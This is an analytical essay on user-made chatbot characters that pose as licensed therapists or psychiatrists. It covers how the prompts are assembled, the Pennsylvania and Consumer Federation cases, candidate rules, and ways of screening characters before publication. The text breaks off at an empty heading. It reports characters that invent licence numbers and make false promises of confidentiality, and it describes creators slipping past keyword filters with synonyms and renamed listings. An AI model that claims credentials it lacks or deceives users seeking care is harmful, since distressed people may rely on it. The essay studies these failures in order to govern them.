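# Governing User-Created AI Characters That Pose as Professionals

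## How a user-made character works

Some chatbot services let members of the public create their own chatbot characters. The creator fills in a form with a name, an opening message and perhaps a few lines of description, then publishes the character for strangers, its users, to find and talk to. A large language model, rather than a person, writes each of the character's replies during the conversation. The model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives.

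Much of this is play. Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, tied roughly one character in four to a particular fandom, on a conservative count. Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, mention characters that simulate public figures, plan trips, play a piece of cheese or act as therapists. Some therapist characters tell users that they hold a professional licence. Anyone who wants to stop such claims has to know where they come from, which can be hard to tell because three parties shape every reply.

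### The platforms and their size

Character.AI, which two former Google engineers founded in 2021, is the best documented of these services. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), five months after Pennsylvania sued it over a character posing as a psychiatrist. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, with a court hearing due on 7 and 8 December and the sale expected to close around the end of that month.

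Meta (2024) launched AI Studio to let anyone build a character and keep it private, share it with friends, or make it public on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and the web. Chai is a separate app with the same basic idea. Chaiverse's *Prompt Guiding Explained*, an undated guide for developers who compete to supply Chai's models, gives a figure of about 5 million user-made characters on the app.

These services differ from companion apps such as Replika, where each customer shapes a single companion and then talks to it. They also differ from general assistants such as ChatGPT, which by default follow instructions from the company that runs them. On a character platform, someone other than the company or the user creates the character, and the user typically knows that person only by a username. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because OpenAI has begun to let its customers build chatbots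 for one another, as Lee and Joseph note.

The Pennsylvania Department of State's May complaint, *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), gives the usual figures for Character.AI's size: over 20 million monthly users and over 18 million characters. Both figures need some caution. The user count comes from a company blog post and may be out of date, since the New York Times was already reporting 20 million in October 2024, a year before Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat. The character count comes from Demand Sage, a statistics site, and Blake and colleagues give a lower figure of more than 10 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that Character.AI's sale covers 21 million accounts, but many accounts on any service are inactive.

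The most reliable count of user-made characters comes from *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai et al., 2026), which collected the public text of 5,761,412 characters by 337,863 creators between April and August 2025. The true total is at least that high. Attention across those characters is very uneven. The median character had 733 interactions, meaning messages exchanged with all its users combined, while the median in the paper's sample of the most popular characters was about 28.8 million.

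### The creation form

Kieserman and colleagues also recorded every field of Character.AI's creation form. The table lists the main fields, with example entries for an invented character, "Dr Mara, psychiatrist".

| Field | Limit (letters and spaces) | What it is for | Entry for Dr Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name (required) | 20 | Appears in the chat and to people browsing | Dr Mara |
| Greeting (required) | 4,096 | First message of a new chat | Hello, I'm Dr Mara. What brings you in today? |
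| Tagline | 50 | A short line that helps users find the character | Psychiatrist |
| Description | 500 | A few sentences about the character | A calm psychiatrist who listens before she speaks. |
| Definition | 32,000 | Backstory, behaviour, manner of speech | Dr Mara asks about sleep, mood and appetite. She keeps her answers short. |
| Visibility | – | Public, unlisted or private | Public (the default) |

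"Dr Mara, psychiatrist" is 21 characters long, one more than the name field allows, so the profession has to go in the tagline. Together the entries make up the character's definition in the broad sense, meaning everything the creator wrote for the model to read. (Character.AI also uses "Definition", with a capital, as the name of its longest field.) Dr Mara's definition doesn't mention a licence, a medical school or a place of work. It also contains none of the slurs or profanity that the platform's keyword filter looks for but does not reliably catch.

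Dr Mara seems more fully written than most characters. A creator needs to supply only a name and a greeting. In Lee and Joseph's sample, gathered between July 2024 and January 2025, only 33% of characters had a long description and only 4% had anything in the Definition field. The second figure may be too low, because creators can make the Definition private, which hides it from an outside crawler. Even so, a typical character seems to consist of little more than a name and a greeting, and the model has to make up the rest during the conversation.

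Other platforms divide the form differently. On Chai, a character consists of a name, a persona and a sample conversation. Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024) lists a name, tagline, description, instructions and example responses, and Meta's software drafts some of that text for the creator. Character.AI has been letting creators add more detail. Its Lorebook feature, in beta since 2026 according to AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*, lets them attach places, histories and backstories to a character.

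### From the form to a reply

Each time a user sends a message, the platform's software builds a new block of text, the prompt, and sends it to the model, which does not remember Dr Mara between messages. Groeneveld, in *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计 [译]*, a Chinese translation of a post about Character.AI's engineering, puts the volume at billions of prompts a day. Groeneveld's list of what goes into a prompt includes the character, the conversation, the type of chat, facts about the user and any experiments the company is running at the time.

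The company has published the software that does the joining. *Prompt Poet* comes with a worked example, bearing a date in June 2024, that shows the order of the pieces. After the date come:

1. the character's name, title and description;
2. the text of the Definition field, line by line, under the label of a "narrator";
3. the user's persona, a self-description that a user can save, under the user's own name;
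4. any pinned message from earlier in the chat;
5. the chat so far;
6. the character's name and a colon.

Because the prompt ends in "Dr Mara:", it is an unfinished script, and the model writes the next speech. A simpler template in the same package opens with an instruction from the company that the model is a chatbot made by Character.AI and is "meant to be helpful and never harmful to humans". The longer example contains no such line, so the published code does not establish what standing instructions the live service uses.

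Meta's system has the same shape. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on the models behind Meta's user-made characters, write the input as

x = [system prompt, character instructions, conversation history]

where the system prompt is the platform's own standing text and the three parts simply follow one another. From there the process is the one that underlies all language models. Given x, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, usually with some element of chance, adds it to the text and repeats the step. For a reply made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, each new token depends on P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), that is, on the whole prompt plus the reply so far. Two users who ask Dr Mara the same question can therefore get different answers.

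Kieserman and colleagues tested whether all the fields a creator fills in on Character.AI reach the model. They made 40 copies of one character, each with its age in only one field (the tagline, description, greeting or Definition, ten copies each), and asked every copy how old it was. Thirty-nine gave the right age and one refused to answer. So even the tagline, which looks like a label for people browsing, goes into the prompt.

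When a long chat exceeds the prompt's maximum length, *Prompt Poet* drops the oldest messages first and keeps the fixed parts. Chai's guide describes a similar rule for a window of only 512 tokens. The persona always stays, up to half the window, while the sample conversation is removed as the real one grows. A character's profession therefore stays in the prompt longer than what users say about it. If a user begins by telling Dr Mara that this is only a game, that remark may be gone from the prompt several hundred messages later, while the word "psychiatrist" is still there.

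### Dr Mara's licence number

After the greeting in the example chat, the user writes that they have felt low for weeks and hardly sleep. The character replies that this sounds exhausting and that medication might help. The user then asks whether Dr Mara is a real psychiatrist licensed in Pennsylvania. The character answers, "Yes, I'm licensed in Pennsylvania. My licence number is PX20417."

The creator never wrote that licence number, and it appears nowhere in the prompt. The prompt contains a psychiatrist character, a patient's question about a licence, and a cue for the psychiatrist to speak. A natural way to continue that scene is "Yes", followed by something that looks like a licence number. The model produces the number the same way it produces the sympathy in the second line, and no step in the process described above checks a register of doctors.

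Role-play software can lead a character to invent credentials by openly framing the chat as fiction. The default instruction in SillyTavern, an open-source program for chatting with characters, asks for the character's next reply in a fictional chat. An invented licence number is an acceptable detail in fiction, but the user may have meant their question seriously.

A second test by Kieserman and colleagues produced the same kind of invention under controlled conditions. They built 50 more copies of their character, this time with different ages in different fields, and asked the same question. No field reliably determined the answer. The more conflicting ages there were, the more likely the character was to give an age that was in none of the fields. An age is much simpler than a medical licence, and these definitions were deliberately confusing, whereas Dr Mara's just leaves the information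 out. But the test shows that a character can state a plain fact about itself that no creator supplied.

A real case closely resembles the invented one. Pennsylvania's investigator searched Character.AI for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, whose public description was "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." During the chat, Emilie claimed a degree from Imperial College London, seven years in practice and registration in the UK. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, Emilie claimed a licence there too and gave a number, PS306189, which is not a valid Pennsylvania medical licence number.

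### Three authors

The creator wrote only the greeting in Dr Mara's chat and the form entries behind it. Without the word "psychiatrist" in those entries, the rest of the chat would not have happened. Creators do not always write even this much themselves. Character.AI's form has an option that replaces the written greeting with a generated variation in each new chat, and on Meta's platform the instructions may have started as a machine-generated draft.

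The platform contributes more to the character than the form suggests. Its model generated both of Dr Mara's replies, including the licence number, and the company decides how that model behaves. Character.AI trains openly available models further for its own purposes, and *Post-training image models for fandom* (2026) says it does this "across our stack, including chat". It also runs several models at once. *introducing PipSqueak 3, ShortSqueak, and (c.ai) lite* (2026) says that users choose a "chat style", new chats start on the newest general style, and existing chats keep the style they had. Dr Mara could therefore admit to being software in one style and give a licence number in another, even if the creator hadn't edited the character.

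Meta's report shows most clearly how much this training changes. Nie and colleagues started from Llama 3.1, Meta's general-purpose model, and retrained it through 15 versions with the stated aim of raising user engagement. To improve how well characters followed their creators' instructions, annotators chatted with them, mildly challenged them to see whether they would keep to their traits and instructions, and tagged the replies that didn't. Over the project, the share of replies that violated instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. For most characters this is an improvement, because a character written as a pirate should keep talking like one. It also means that the platform determines how closely characters follow their creators' instructions, whether or not those instructions are harmless.

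The user is the third author. Dr Mara's definition does not mention Pennsylvania. The user named the state in a question, and the character repeated it in a false claim. Users also contribute through their saved personas and, more slowly, through feedback. *Character Book*, Character.AI's guide for creators, lists four influences on a reply: the character's attributes, training from conversations (star ratings, for example), the user's persona and the current conversation. It warns creators that a character may follow a user who changes the subject. The list fairly describes what creators and users contribute, but it leaves out the company's own model and instructions.

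It can be hard for an outsider to tell whether a character's statement was written by its creator or generated by the model. Emilie's public description contains no licence number, but a creator can hide the Definition field, and the complaint does not report what Emilie's contained. It is much more likely that the model invented the number, because Emilie gave it in answer to a question about the investigator's home state. Character.AI can check, because its software assembles the prompt, but the investigator, like any other user, could see only the listing and the chat.

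## What counts as impersonating a professional, and how common it is

Few people would defend the character Emilie for giving a false licence number to someone who had described feeling sad, empty and tired. Most characters with professional jobs are harder to judge, because "I'm a psychiatrist" can be a line in a story or a lie to someone who needs help.

### From a hospital drama to a licence number

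A hospital drama is at the harmless end. The character is a surgeon, the user plays a nurse, and they are operating on a patient. The surgeon may boast about a medical degree or call for a drug, but this is part of the story, and any sensible rule would permit it.

A character named "Psychologist" is a less clear-cut case. One was among the ten most-used characters in Lee and Joseph's data, and it greeted users with "Hello, I'm a Psychologist. What brings you here today?" If such a character only listens and asks gentle questions, it does little that a patient friend couldn't, but its name still suggests training it doesn't have.

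Dr Mara goes further by giving clinical advice in role. If a user describes weeks of poor sleep, for example, the character might suggest a particular drug and dose. The user could act on this, and a wrong dose is dangerous whether or not the character mentions a licence.

Then the user sincerely asks whether Dr Mara has a licence, and the character says yes. This is professional impersonation in the strict sense because the character tells the user, as fact, that it has a licence, when nobody behind it holds one.

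In the worst case, the character also gives a licence number and promises confidentiality. The number makes its claim to be a professional look checkable, and the promise encourages the user to reveal more. The promise also misleads the user about what the company does with the chat, which is a separate falsehood from the character's claimed identity.

A single chat can cover most of this range. In the Pennsylvania Department of State's account, Emilie first offered to book an assessment. The investigator asked whether Emilie could do the assessment to see if medication might help, and the character replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". The claims about credentials, which were the most serious part, came only after that, so anyone who judged Emilie on the first few replies would have missed them.

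### Three possible rules

A platform or legislature could define impersonation by the character's job title, its claim to a credential, or the advice it gives. The table shows how a simple version of each rule would apply to the five cases.

| Case | Ban the job title | Ban the credential claim | Ban the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon in a hospital drama | Forbids it, wrongly | Allows it, if the rule exempts fiction | Allows it, if the rule exempts fiction |
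| "Psychologist" that only listens | Forbids it, probably wrongly | Allows it | Allows it |
| Dr Mara suggests a drug and dose | Forbids it | Allows it, wrongly | Forbids it |
| Dr Mara claims a licence when asked | Forbids it | Forbids it | Allows it, wrongly |
| Dr Mara gives a number and promises confidentiality | Forbids it | Forbids the number but not the promise | Allows it, wrongly |

Banning job titles is the easiest rule to apply, because software can search listings for words such as "therapist". In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America, an association of non-profit consumer groups, asked for something close to this in *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), a complaint to state and federal regulators backed by 22 organisations. The groups wanted Character.AI to stop users from creating characters presented as licensed mental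 health providers at the very least, and as doctors and lawyers too. They noted that the platform already blocked some characters, such as Superman and Adolf Hitler.

A title ban would also remove fictional professionals such as Dr Watson and the surgeons in hospital dramas. Creators could get round it fairly easily. The most popular therapy character that the Consumer Federation found on Meta's platform was named "therapyy", and a simple word filter might miss the extra y. A creator could also leave the profession out of the listing and describe the character as a good listener. The character might still claim to have a licence when a user asks, and a title ban would not cover that. Pennsylvania's lawyers nevertheless argue that using the title "psychiatrist" is enough by itself to count as holding out.

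Banning credential claims comes closest to targeting the lie itself. It allows "Psychologist", and also the surgeon if the rule covers only claims that a character makes to the user as fact. But it also allows Dr Mara to recommend a dose of lithium, as long as licences never come up. The ban is also hard to apply to hints. When the Consumer Federation asked a Character.AI therapist for its licence number, the character refused, saying that its code of ethics forbade therapists from sharing such numbers. That reply makes no new claim to a licence, yet it would probably reassure a user more than silence would. Emilie's "remit as a Doctor" is a similar hint.

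Banning the advice protects users from a dangerous dose whichever character suggests it. Seven US states have taken roughly this approach by banning AI therapy chatbots, as Ruder reports in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026). But advice is hard to define. A strict definition would forbid a character from telling a tired user to sleep more or see a doctor, while a loose one depends too much on phrasing. Meta's internal standards prohibited its AI from giving definitive legal, healthcare or financial advice with language such as "I recommend", according to *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, a Reuters report published in Dawn in August 2025. "Medication might help" contains no such language, but from a character that claims to be a psychiatrist it could easily carry more weight than "I recommend" from a character playing a pirate. An advice ban also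 allows a character to claim a licence it doesn't have, as long as it only listens and gives no advice.

For impersonation itself, I think the credential rule is the best of these, but it needs two changes.

A rule against impersonating professionals should cover promises of confidentiality as well as claims to hold a licence, and it should exempt claims that are plainly part of a story. Bad advice needs a separate rule, based on how much harm the advice could do rather than on the character's job.

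### When a question is sincere

A rule that exempts stories depends on telling a real question from a line of dialogue. Phillips, a technology law scholar, shows in *The Ticker Tape* that this distinction can be blurred. In November 2026, Phillips asked characters on several services whether they were human. An Oscar Wilde character on Character.AI answered "I am quite human, I assure you" and went on to talk about champagne. Of two characters on a smaller app, Nastia, one said it was "not quite human" and the other said it was "fully flesh and blood".

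Few people would call the Oscar Wilde answer a fraud, even though the question was plain. Dr Mara's "yes" has the same form, but a user might rely on it.

Emilie's public description makes the problem worse, because "You are her patient" gives every user a part to play. A user who then describes depression could be ill or acting. Pennsylvania's investigator had also made a character on the platform to talk to others, so Character.AI could argue that the chat looked like role-play from the start.

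Some questions are still much more likely to be sincere than others. A user who asks about a licence in a particular state, or for a number to look up, wants information that is useful mainly outside the story. Staying in role with a serious user is also the worse mistake, because that user may put off seeing a doctor. A user who was only playing loses just a moment of immersion if Dr Mara steps out of role for one reply. Platforms should therefore treat a question about a licence as sincere when they are unsure.

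### What the platforms' rules cover

Character.AI's written rules come closest to an advice ban. *Professional Advice Prohibition*, from ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' policies, gives the wording as of 11 May 2026: "Don't seek to receive or provide medical, legal, financial, or tax advice". ConductAtlas found the same text on 21 October. The rule addresses users and does not mention the model that writes the answers, so a distressed person who asks Dr Mara about medication is breaking it.

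The same guidelines contain an impersonation clause, recorded in ConductAtlas' *Impersonation Prohibition*, that protects "public figures or private individuals" from people who would use their name or likeness. The clause doesn't apply to Dr Mara, who is an invented person.

Meta's terms were similar when the Consumer Federation of America quoted them in May 2025. Users could not "solicit professional advice", with medical, financial and legal advice as examples, or use Meta's AIs to "deceive or mislead others". According to Somantix Ledger, which tracks changes to such documents, Meta at some point removed "psychological" from the examples. Therapy may still count as professional advice, but the change does not make the rule clearer.

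ARPU's *Meta's AI Chatbot Tool Abused to Create Bots Depicting Hitler, Jesus* lists several kinds of character that Meta also prohibits in AI Studio: religious figures, real people who haven't consented, people who died within the past 100 years, and trademarked fictional characters. None of these categories covers an invented therapist, and in its 2024 handbook for creators Meta even suggests making "a space to just vent or get support", although it also tells them not to exaggerate what their characters can do.

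OpenAI lets customers publish custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions. For comparison, ConductAtlas quotes a general OpenAI clause that reads "Don't claim to be human when directly and sincerely asked" and also prohibits misleading impersonation of real people or organisations. The clause does not mention custom GPTs or licences, but it is the only one here that addresses whether the user is asking sincerely.

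Two smaller platforms have rules that cover the listing itself. AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model tells the story. Its *Community Guidelines* (copyright 2023) forbid players to publish professional advice, including therapy, or anything "professing the ability to deliver the same". Cantina is an adults-only social app whose members can make characters and add them to group chats. Its *Community Guidelines and Policies* (undated) prohibit names, descriptions and avatars that deliberately misrepresent what a character is for, and also prohibit misleading or harmful advice on sensitive topics.

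| Platform | Date of the text | Closest rule | Does it cover Dr Mara's false licence claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | May and October 2026 | No impersonating real people | No, because Dr Mara is invented |
| Meta | May 2025 | No using AIs to deceive others | Possibly, but the rule is addressed to users |
| OpenAI | May 2026 | No claiming to be human when sincerely asked | By implication, since only a person can hold a medical licence |
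| AI Dungeon | 2023 | No publishing a claim to be able to give professional advice | It covers the listing, but probably not a reply in a private chat |
| Cantina | Undated | No deliberately misleading names or descriptions | It covers the listing at most |

None of these clauses mentions a professional licence. Most also govern what people write or ask for, but the model usually writes the false claim. If Dr Mara's creator never mentioned a licence and the user only asked a question, it is hard to say who broke the rule.

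### How many characters claim to be therapists

Nobody outside the companies knows how common professional impersonation is. In the largest relevant study, Lee and Joseph crawled Character.AI and collected 3,023,955 characters. They started with the creators on the site's homepage and traced the accounts each user followed, reaching about 1.27 million users. They randomly selected up to five characters from each user.

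They then analysed 2,135,118 English greetings. To find common themes, they removed names, used software to turn each greeting into numbers that reflect its meaning, and grouped greetings with similar numbers. Therapy characters formed one of the 15 themes with the largest share of interactions. The paper reports that some characters explicitly claim to act as therapists, but it doesn't count them.

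Any count from these groups would be rough. People who checked a sample of greetings agreed with the software's choice of theme 69% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. Lee and Joseph advise readers to trust the relative sizes of themes more than their absolute sizes.

The study probably also misses many therapists, because it excluded greetings of 50 letters or fewer. "Hello, I'm Dr Mara. What brings you in today?" comes to 45, including spaces, so Dr Mara would not have made the cut. "Psychologist" has almost the same greeting and gets in with 54. At the other end, the search for themes left out 353,604 greetings that were longer than 500 letters. It also didn't look at taglines, which is where a character such as "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" makes its claim. (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy, a common form of talking therapy.)

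Even a perfect count of greetings would show only what creators wrote. The greeting for "Psychologist" doesn't mention a licence, but the character might still claim to have one if a user asks. The greeting also doesn't show whether users are in distress or writing a comedy. Lee and Joseph say they studied how people create characters, not how people use them.

Searches on the platforms give a minimum count of these characters. When the Consumer Federation of America searched for "licensed therapist" on Character.AI, it found three characters whose taglines claimed a licence and around sixty others related to therapy. A year later, Pennsylvania's investigator searched for "psychiatry" and found a large number of characters, according to the complaint. Neither search shows how many of those characters would lie about a licence. The most useful figure would be the share of chats in which a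 user asks about credentials and the character makes a false claim. Only the platforms have the records to calculate this.

### What the Consumer Federation tested

The best-known examples are in the Consumer Federation's complaint. The Federation's testers chose the most popular therapy characters on Character.AI ("Therapist") and Meta's platform ("therapyy") and asked them about licences and privacy.

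The character "Therapist" claimed to be a Licensed Clinical Professional Counselor who had worked in therapy since 1999. In one transcript, this claim appears in the opening message, which the character's creator normally writes, so it may not have come from the model. The character then promised confidentiality except in the case of a subpoena, but Character.AI's privacy policy allowed the company to use chats for purposes including model training and marketing.

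On Meta's platform, a character called "therapyy" claimed to be licensed in Washington DC, New York and Maryland, and soon afterwards in 33 other jurisdictions. It offered a "secure link" to proof of its licences, but the page didn't exist. The tester's device was regularly in Washington and Maryland, and the tester had lived in New York, but the complaint doesn't establish whether Meta's software used that information. The character also said that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, protected everything the user told it.

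In the most informative test, the Consumer Federation created a "Trauma therapist" on Character.AI and stated in the character's details and description that it was unlicensed. A tester then asked for its licence numbers and said they were glad to find a licensed therapist. The character replied that it was licensed in North Carolina, gave the number 5255, and named the state's social work board as the issuer. The board's public register listed no one with that number.

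This test rules out the simplest excuse, that a dishonest creator wrote the claim, because the creator had written the opposite. But the question was leading because it assumed that the character had a licence, and the complaint describes only one exchange. A neutral question might have produced a truthful answer some or most of the time.

That limit applies to all hand-picked tests. They can prove that a platform's characters are able to make false claims and that its safeguards didn't stop them that day, but they can't measure how often this happens. Replies vary by chance and, on Character.AI, with the chat style, and a group preparing a complaint has an incentive to publish the worst ones. A better test would draw characters at random from search results, ask each one the same neutral question in many fresh chats, and report every answer.

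The evidence is stronger because it comes from several sources. The complaint also quotes a 404 Media journalist who asked a therapist character on Meta's platform about its credentials. The character claimed a doctorate and more than ten years of experience, gave the licence number LP94372, and offered to help verify it.

The Consumer Federation of America's follow-up, *No License Required* (2026), suggests that the problem lasted. Researchers held open-ended conversations with five of the most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI. Their report, published in January, described weak guardrails, sycophancy and poor privacy protection. All five characters told the researcher that the conversation was confidential, according to Rijo's *What the therapist bot heard* (2026). One reply ended "stays just between you and me. That's a promise."

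The result was five out of five, but five is a small sample. If the researchers had picked the characters at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 100% (95% confidence interval). They picked popular characters instead, so the result is better evidence about what many users encounter than about therapist characters in general.

### Whether users believe the claims

No one seems to have directly measured how many users believe a character that claims to be licensed. The Consumer Federation's testers and Pennsylvania's investigator all knew they were talking to software. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses technology for families, warned in 2025 that characters' claims to be real "could create confusion about reality", which is a reasonable worry but not a finding about what users think.

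Research on related questions suggests that users see chatbots in very different ways. Lee and Joseph cite 2024 work by Song and colleagues on people who turn to chatbots for mental health support. Some saw the chatbot as an inanimate thing, like a diary, while others thought it was fully conscious. Blake and colleagues point to studies in which young people describe AI characters as a game, a diary or a way of coping rather than as a friend. People with such different views are unlikely to react to a licence number in the same way.

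A user may also know that Dr Mara is software but assume that a licensed psychiatrist designed or checked it. The same user can believe the promise of confidentiality, which is more plausible than the licence because a company could keep chats private. Rijo reported that a bidder in Character.AI's bankruptcy offered $10 million in November 2026 for assets that included users' chats.

### What a ban would take away

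A broad ban would take away characters that many users benefit from. Blake and colleagues studied discussions among 4,172 members of Character.AI's official Discord community and found that people used characters mainly to manage their emotions, experiment creatively, and work out their identities. These members were unusually keen users, and half were between 13 and 17, an age group that Character.AI has since barred from open-ended chat. The study shows that these uses exist and matter to people, but not how common they are among the remaining adult users.

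Lee and Joseph found characters that support transgender and autistic users, who may have no one to talk to elsewhere. They also cite studies of Replika in which some users reported better wellbeing. This suggests that removing every therapist character would deprive some users of support, though it doesn't show that these characters work as therapy.

The interests of fiction writers also matter. Blake and colleagues note that in a study by the AI company Anthropic, software for spotting harmful conversations often mislabelled games of Dungeons & Dragons. A filter that looks for doctors and drugs would presumably make similar mistakes with hospital dramas, which would hurt the people writing them.

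The case for a ban rests on who is likely to use these characters. People look for a therapist when they are unwell, which is a bad time to have to work out whether a character is joking. The quality of the help is also in doubt. The Consumer Federation of America cites a Stanford study from May 2025 in which language models gave stigmatising answers about people with mental health conditions and responded badly to some common and critical conditions. Those models are well over a year old, and newer ones may do better, but the finding is a reason to worry about a therapist character even when it clearly discloses that it has no licence.

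Much of the disagreement is about whether the comfort users get from these characters depends on the lie. For most users it probably doesn't. Someone who wants to talk to "Psychologist" can still do so if the character admits, when asked, that it has no licence and can't promise privacy. Supporters of a ban can reply that the job title alone may keep people from seeking real care, and there is no good evidence either way. In its complaint, the Consumer Federation asks for a ban on creating such characters, but it also lists truthful answers about licences and confidentiality among the changes the companies could easily make.

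## Checking characters before they are published

A platform can first apply a rule to Dr Mara when the creator presses publish. Nobody has talked to the character yet, so the check has to start from the form. A thorough check would run the text through a keyword filter, give it to a classifier or a language model, hold test conversations with the draft character, and send doubtful cases to a person. The platform would then publish the character, publish it with limits, or refuse it.

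Outside researchers have confirmed only the keyword filter on Character.AI. Most of the evidence on the other steps comes from OpenAI's GPT Store, a public catalogue of custom GPTs that opened in January 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store* announced a "new review system" with both human and automated checks. OpenAI is now phasing out custom GPTs. According to its *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, personal accounts can no longer publish them, and the standard retirement date is 11 December 2026. Several teams audited the store while it was busy, and their results are the best available guide to what such a check can do.

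### The form and the keyword filter

A platform can see more than its users can, including a Definition field that the creator has hidden and whatever else the same account has made. *GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found one account that had created 97 GPTs in four hours, all of them meant to get AI-written text past detectors. The form may hold little more than a name and a greeting, though, and it can't show what a user will ask or what the model will answer.

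A keyword filter checks the form against a list of forbidden words. Kieserman and colleagues verified that Character.AI has a basic one, which blocks slurs and profanity as the creator enters them. They also found a published character described as a "pedophile", which was still online several months after they reported it. They took this as a sign that the platform enforces the filter inconsistently, but it is only one character, and the word may not have been on the list. A human reviewer would surely have rejected the character.

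Such a filter would pass Dr Mara. Adding "psychiatrist" to the list would effectively ban the job title, even in fiction, and adding "licensed therapist" would block an honest creator who writes "not a licensed therapist".

Creators can also avoid banned words. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found "girlfriend" GPTs with a simple search, although OpenAI's rules forbade them. It warned that creators would replace banned words with synonyms. Shen and colleagues reported that "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]" disappeared from the store around the end of July 2024, and that a few days later its creator dropped the label and published "Vortex GPT".

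### Classifiers and language-model reviewers

In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) put 5,000 risky questions to 100 popular and 100 randomly chosen characters on each of 16 platforms, and used software to grade the answers. On average, 65.1% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 17.7% for general-purpose models. The researchers then trained a classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones) to pick out the least safe characters using features such as occupation, personality and popularity.

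The best version reached an F1 score of 0.81 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of offenders caught. It did worse on particular kinds of harm. For fraud and deception, the category closest to a false licence, the best score was below 0.67.

Characters with conventional professions gave safer answers than average, while villains and gang members gave less safe ones. The word "psychiatrist" could therefore lead a classifier trained on general risk to rate Dr Mara as safer.

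A language model can apply a written rule more directly. Shen and colleagues collected 755,297 GPTs and had a small version of GPT-4o score each one's name, description and suggested opening questions for several kinds of misuse. It scored each GPT three times, and they used the average. To decide how high a score should count as a flag, two of the researchers labelled 459 GPTs by hand:

| Score needed for a flag | Share of flags that were right | Share of misused GPTs caught |
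|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 74% | 83% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 21% |

They chose a cut-off of 0.70, at which the model flagged 3,166 GPTs. Two human reviewers both confirmed 2,051 of these, or 65%. The right-hand column makes the method look better than it is, because the sample left out any offending GPTs that the model scored below 0.50.

The audit left out health, legal and financial advice because OpenAI's guidelines on those subjects had become too unclear to apply, so it has no figure for characters like Dr Mara. Even a clear rule against claiming a licence wouldn't have helped much, because Dr Mara claims one only in conversation, and a reviewer who reads only the character's text would approve it. That reviewer would have had even less reason to reject the Consumer Federation of America's "Trauma therapist", whose definition said it was unlicensed.

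The platform could instead ask the reviewing model to flag any character that a user might mistake for a real professional. That would catch Dr Mara, but probably also the surgeon in the hospital drama. The text alone often isn't enough to tell the two apart, so the obvious next step is to talk to the characters.

### Test conversations

*Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) did this with 782 custom GPTs. The researchers found the GPTs by searching OpenAI's store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", which matched three of OpenAI's prohibitions: romantic companionship, compromising other people's privacy, and academic dishonesty. GPT-4o wrote five direct requests for each GPT, based on its description. Software typed these into the ChatGPT website, and GPT-4o judged the replies against a more detailed version of OpenAI's rules. A GPT failed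 if any reply broke the rules.

Overall, 58.7% of the GPTs failed. The failure rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for those related to cybersecurity. The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of search terms, so it isn't an estimate for the whole store. It also depends on the number of requests, since each extra request gives a GPT another chance to fail. The automated judge seems to have been reliable on direct requests, with 97.5% accuracy on 40 exchanges that a person had labelled. But the team didn't test medical or legal GPTs, and thought that experts in those fields would have to validate the judgments first.

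The more important result for Dr Mara is that the underlying model, rather than the creators' instructions, seems to have been responsible for many of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues put the same requests to ordinary ChatGPT, without any creator's instructions. In the 688 cases they could repeat, GPT-4 got the same pass or fail as the custom GPT 93% of the time. One widely used GPT offered only to search and summarise documents, but it wrote a complete university essay when asked. Its description gave no warning of this because the ability came from the underlying model.

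Character.AI trains its models for role-play, so what creators write may matter more there than it did in OpenAI's store. Still, if Dr Mara fails a test by inventing a licence, many other therapist characters on the same model will probably fail too. Refusing each one would penalise creators for a fault the company could fix once, in the model or its instructions.

The test itself could be very simple. Software opens a new chat with Dr Mara, asks whether she is licensed in Pennsylvania, and checks the answer. It has to do this more than once because replies vary by chance. If a character makes a false claim in a fraction q of chats, the probability that n separate test chats all miss it is

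(1 − q)ⁿ

A character that lies in one chat out of five has a 33% chance of passing five tests, but only about a 1% chance of passing twenty. One that lies in 1% of chats would still pass twenty tests 82% of the time, and if it became popular, it could lie to a lot of people.

Single questions also miss claims that come up only later in a conversation, as Emilie's did. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained language models to pose as realistic users and look for rule violations over several turns. The trained models found more violations, and a wider range of them, than models of the same design without this training. They were tested on AI agents that use software tools, but the method should work on characters too.

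Long automated tests are possible on Character.AI. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes one that ran nine simulated users through 25 scenarios with two characters, a boyfriend and a girlfriend, and collected 1,586 exchanges. Testing each of 18 million characters this thoroughly would take about 14 billion exchanges, so a platform would have to reserve long tests for characters that look risky.

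A pass can also go out of date if the creator edits the character or the company releases a new chat style that changes how the character answers the licence question. A platform would need to repeat the test after either change.

### Human reviewers and their decisions

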